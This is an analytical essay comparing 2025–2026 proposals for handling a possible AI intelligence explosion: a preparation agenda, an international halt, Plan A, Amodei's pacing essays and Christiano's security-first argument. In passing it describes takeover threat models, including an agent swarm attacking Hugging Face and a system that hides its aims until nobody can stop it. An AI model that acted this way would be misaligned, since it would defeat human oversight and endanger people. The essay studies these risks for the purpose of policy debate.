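In early 2025 the group mostly proposed ways to prepare for very rapid progress. By the end of 2026, many of its members wanted to slow that progress down, and so did the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposals differ most in what they would require of rival companies and countries, and in whether anyone could check that those rivals were keeping their commitments.

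### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse published the broadest programme, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in March 2025. They ask readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving within ten years, with politicians thinking no faster than before. People would walk on the moon in 1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.

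The two authors then estimate how much research such a decade would take. They use the same kind of equation as the models of a software explosion, but apply it to technology as a whole, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which in the model improves technology by 4% × 0.75/2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times as fast from the first day, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because discoveries get harder ten times as quickly. Over the decade, that comes to:

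21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

If effort grows steadily instead of jumping at the start, it has to roughly double every year, an increase of about a thousandfold in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could easily supply this. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase the size of training runs once AI matches human researchers. But each year the computing power for running models still doubles, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which under the equation yields more than three centuries of progress. The returns to research in the equation are only 0.75/2.4, or about 0.3, so technological progress as a whole doesn't keep accelerating by itself, but the argument requires only that the supply of AI researchers keep growing.

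It also needs thinking to make up for a shortage of laboratories and experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving thinking a 70% weight in research and physical inputs 30%, which raises the required increase in thinking to about 7,400-fold, still far below ten-million-fold. But in their formula, enough thinking can always replace an experiment (σ = 1). With the same weights and σ at 0.5, unlimited thinking would raise research effort at most 3.3-fold and make progress at most 2.5 times as fast, unless people or robots also built more laboratories.

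They reasonably reply that mathematics and computer science need few laboratories, that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the best experiments, and that companies would have strong reasons to build more equipment. In a footnote they use a more pessimistic model, in which research increasingly has to wait for experiments that must run one after another. In that model, ten million times as much effort makes progress about 13 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries getting harder, and they concede that their case "no longer seems clear". A century of progress in a decade is therefore plausible in fields that rely mainly on thought and computing, but much less certain for technology as a whole.

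### What can wait for AI's help

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the hard decisions that such a decade would bring "grand challenges". Besides alignment, they list new weapons, seizures of power, regimes that become impossible to remove, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of space and the effect of AI on public debate. They also include opportunities that governments might miss, since AI could make everyone rich or help enemies reach agreements.

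Many in the group would leave every problem except alignment to an aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait, but not those that will arrive before AI can solve them, those that can only be solved early, or those where early work affects how soon AI can help and whom it helps.

| Problem | What could happen | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs | AI soon overtakes the work people do by hand | yes |
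| Settling space | the first country to arrive takes the resources and dominates the rest | partly, if countries first agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System |
| Public debate | AI argues convincingly for any falsehood, or people stop listening to arguments | no, because AI may do the damage before it can help repair it |
| Autonomous weapons | early rules shape how many drones armies build later | no, because governments are setting the rules now |
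| Seizure of power | a leader with a loyal automated army no longer needs human supporters | no, because whoever seizes power early will control the superintelligence |

The United States and China might agree to share power over the world's future resources while neither knows who will build superintelligence first, since each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of those resources to a 20% chance of all of them. They would have to agree early, because once one side has won, it has no reason to share. For the same reason, the winner might break the agreement, and the loser could not enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who make this proposal, suggest that countries might one day build AI-run armies that verifiably obey a treaty, but nobody knows how to do this.

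Most of their other recommendations are less ambitious. They want democracies to spread data centres and chip production among themselves, so that no one country or company controls them all. They want voters and shareholders to put responsible people in charge before the critical period, because replacing a president or a chief executive can take years. They also recommend that developers build AI tools for forecasting and checking facts, and that governments remove rules that stop officials from using them. One country could do much of this without its rivals' cooperation, and much of it would be useful even if no explosion came. But none of it would slow an explosion, so people who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone think we won't live to benefit from it.

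### An international halt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, are in that position. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so they can't choose what goals the systems end up with. They conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would pursue its own aims and kill us as a side effect, whoever builds it.

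Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty that puts all powerful AI chips under supervision. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and anyone who owned more would have to accept monitoring. Running at 40% of their top speed, eight such chips would take about 200 years to repeat GPT-4's training run. But if the computation needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, five years of research would cut that to ten months. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research on more efficient algorithms. Inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a data centre.

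Under the proposal, if a country refused to comply, the others would sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them, even if it had nuclear weapons. This follows from the proposal's premise that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since a war that some people survive would be better. Governments that shared the premise would have little reason to cheat, but one that saw a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of dominating the world might well take the gamble, and might also fight anyone who tried to stop it. The proposal therefore depends on persuading the leaders of every major power to accept a premise that many AI researchers don't believe.

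A version of the idea has reached the US Congress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. An American law can't bind companies in other countries, so on its own it would be much weaker than the treaty.

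### Plan A

On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project released an alternative it had spent most of a year on, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is called "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) defends the scenario by arguing that few people can even describe what handling the arrival of superintelligence well would look like. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* reads it as a claim that only a treaty on compute will be enough, because AI companies' promises are too weak.

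| | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Yudkowsky and Soares | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it requires | early laws, institutions and AI tools | no large training runs and no research on better algorithms | ten years of limits on AI and robot production |
| Who would verify it | mostly each country's own institutions | an international body that monitors chips | governments, under a treaty between the United States and China |
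| What it assumes about rivals | little, except for deals to share power | they fear superintelligence too, or give way to force | they would rather bargain than race |

A halt would give safety researchers more time than Plan A, but it would also make successful cheating more valuable. Suppose a country hides 100,000 chips from the inspectors and uses them for a secret AI project. Under Plan A, supervised projects keep improving, so the secret one would probably stay behind them. If the world had instead dismantled its chip industry, the secret project might be the most advanced anywhere.

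Even with its limits, the plan would allow growth that is very fast by ordinary standards. A reader of the announcement quotes a footnote that apparently means world output would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s under the plan, doubling roughly every 16 months. Governments would have to enforce the limits while the economy changed faster than any economy ever has, and while everyone could see how much more money they might make without them.

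Another reader objects that the scenario assumes American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. He argues that leaders who came to think superintelligence was near and dangerous would be more likely to nationalise the AI companies than to leave them in private hands. He has a point, since nationalisation is a simpler election promise than a treaty with China. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubts that anything so strange could persuade policymakers.

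In a reply to comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a co-author says that by the end of the plan, people should mostly hand the remaining problems over to AI. He admits that it may be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy for this, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing the future to AI, but fears that the known alternatives look even worse once a superintelligence exists. He concludes that people without a good plan for an aligned superintelligence should stop trying to build one. Ten extra years would help with this problem only if people used them to work out what they wanted.

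### The companies turn to slowing down

In June 2026 Amodei was still asking for inspections rather than a slower pace. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal. Outside experts would test the most powerful models, and a government agency could block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. The rules would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research.

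The following month, employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". "Pace" is a weaker word than "pause". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety advocate Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not strapping a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour. Mowshowitz thinks most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents do. The opponents don't have an intelligence explosion in mind when they picture fast progress, and the signatories want to avoid one. So the two sides disagree about what is likely to happen as much as about what they want.

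Amodei adopted the phrase two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*.

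The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. First, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as test the finished ones. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

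Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought companies could hold back new abilities from the public but were unlikely to slow their research. Holding back abilities might prevent some misuse, but it would do nothing to prevent an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model to build the next one without releasing it.

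The second step also has a legal problem, because competition law is meant to stop rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, whatever their reasons. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were already advising AI companies on how to limit this risk in November, in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. Amodei recognised that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

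Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. That reading has some basis, because Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. He thinks a larger American lead would make it safer for American companies to slow down. He may be right, but he is asking China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind.

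### A speed limit for the feedback loop

Amodei (2026) published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He argues that the size of the danger depends on how people build and govern AI, and therefore proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally. Independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and wait 60 to 90 days before using each powerful new model to help build its successor.

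The waiting period directly affects the feedback loop. In the example of AI generations that take 12 months to build, then 6, then 3 and so on, each new model would have to wait before starting on the next one.

| Waiting period | Tenth generation ready after | Most generations a year after that |
|---|---|---|
| none | just under 24 months | no limit |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 28 months | 26 |
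| 60 days | 42 months | 6 |
| 90 days | 51 months | 4 |

With any fixed wait, infinitely many generations can't fit into a finite time, and a 90-day wait more than doubles the time to reach the tenth generation. But the table is calculated as if all work on the next model stops during the wait, and people and older models could continue it. The rule also limits only how often a new model joins the research, not how much better each one is. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI objects that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically from where it is now. He is right about the next few generations, which take longer than 90 days anyway. The limit would matter more once AI could build a successor within weeks.

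Amodei opposes AI building its successors with no human involvement. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from Freedom Bunker, quotes him as calling it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause if every country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei mainly objects to falling behind or to stopping at all.

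Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, criticize approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval. Mowshowitz similarly doubts that audits will be effective, because a company determined to meet only the letter of the rules could write an unhelpful risk report. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam makes the opposite complaint, that Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining who will control the officials. His objection applies even more strongly to a halt or to Plan A, which would give governments much more power over AI.

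### Do the companies mean it?

Anthropic has taken some of these steps without waiting for a law. According to Freedom Bunker, it delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it bars each new model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

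A six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company in that position, but it barely changes the pace of progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Even if all work stopped for six weeks, a company moving at that speed would still make about 21 months' worth of progress in a year. The delay applies only to the training run, so the researchers can keep improving their methods.

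Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but says Anthropic's lobbying contradicts it. According to Common Dreams, he claims that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than any federal law and that companies should stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. As a test, Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

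OpenAI has begun to admit evaluators, though Mowshowitz thinks neither it nor Anthropic gives them the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI has also published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, and OpenAI suggests using it to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity would be hard to use as a speed limit, since a model can get much better at research through later training that doesn't improve its predictions of ordinary text.

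Other companies have been less restrained. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Altman had feared this when he told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down but that competitors might not want to coordinate. A company that slows down alone gives up customers and influence, and others may build the most advanced models instead.

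### Christiano's case for securing the methods first

In November 2026 Paul Christiano argued for a more immediate step in three public lectures in Toronto, speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. The lectures were part of a series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, and Christiano and Wiblin published them with an introduction. Christiano began by saying that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the odds of a takeover at "something like a coin flip". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems run the world and people can no more stop them than you or I could stop the American army.

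In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano was more specific about the near future. He saw "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of a takeover in the next year, and "significantly more than a 10% risk" if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them down. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if developers do not slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the last two numbers imply that the chance of a takeover, given superintelligence within the year, is well over 30%.

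Christiano told his audience that he has no quantitative model or comparable past events to base these numbers on, so any number is somebody's opinion. His time frame is also loose. He saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months in the first lecture and, according to BetaKit (2026), in "six to 18 months" in the second. He relies partly on an analogy with mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October than the field had in the previous decade. He thinks AI research could speed up in the same way, though he accepts that it is messier and needs more computing power.

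His proposal depends more on the order of events than on the numbers. Suppose a company builds a dangerous system and wants to stop and make it safe. If its security is poor, somebody can steal the system or the methods behind it and carry on, so stopping achieves little. A company that wants to be able to slow down later must therefore protect its secrets first. Until it does, rivals may soon obtain any improvement it makes to its algorithms.

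*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's evidence that security is poor: "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms "right now", and estimates that fixing security would take at least months, possibly six to 12. He admits few people share this view.

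Politicians who don't fear an AI takeover could accept much of this argument, because they don't want China to steal American research either. The proposal also avoids some of the problems of a treaty, since a few companies could act on it at once. But Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A halt of that length could use up the whole lead if Chinese companies progress on their own. It would use up much less if they mostly copy American methods, because they would run out of new ones to copy. American companies could also keep buying chips and training models with the algorithms they already have.

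Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find a solution during the explosion, which is another reason to want that period to last as long as possible.

### Would a delay help?

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks most of this effort is misdirected. If AI can reach a threshold that starts an explosion, halving the rate of progress only moves the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt could prevent the explosion, and he does not believe anyone could achieve one. He also does not expect alignment research to keep up, because in an explosion the superintelligence would do that research and decide its own alignment.

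Smith's point about dates is correct, and it gets stronger as the threshold gets closer. If the threshold is a year away, halving the pace gains only one more year. But two extra years would be very valuable if companies used them to secure their systems, or if governments used them to set up the inspections a treaty needs. He also treats the explosion as a single event, although its speed could depend on rules as well as technology. A mandatory wait between generations would do more after the threshold than before it, if every leading developer complied and people could still control the models.

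Smith adds that steady progress will soon make AI superhuman in most fields anyway, so an explosion may not be much more dangerous than what is already happening. This is a good reason to take some precautions that don't depend on an explosion. Speed still matters, though, because a government with ten years to react can correct mistakes it would have no time to notice in six months.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would rather make society resilient than try to control how fast AI improves or who can have it. They want governments to strengthen the defences around AI, for example by using it to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create new dangers, because a single failure could affect everyone and whoever held it would have too much power. MacAskill and Moorhouse share the worry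 about power, and the AI tools they propose for making better decisions would fit into a resilience programme.

Resilience needs no treaty and gives no country a reason to cheat. It works best against harms that start small, because people can learn from the first computer attack before a worse one arrives. It protects much less against a system that hides its aims until nobody can stop it, the case Christiano and Yudkowsky fear most. A government unsure which kind of danger it faces could begin with better security at the AI companies, which would make it harder for criminals to steal a model and easier for the companies to stop if they had to.
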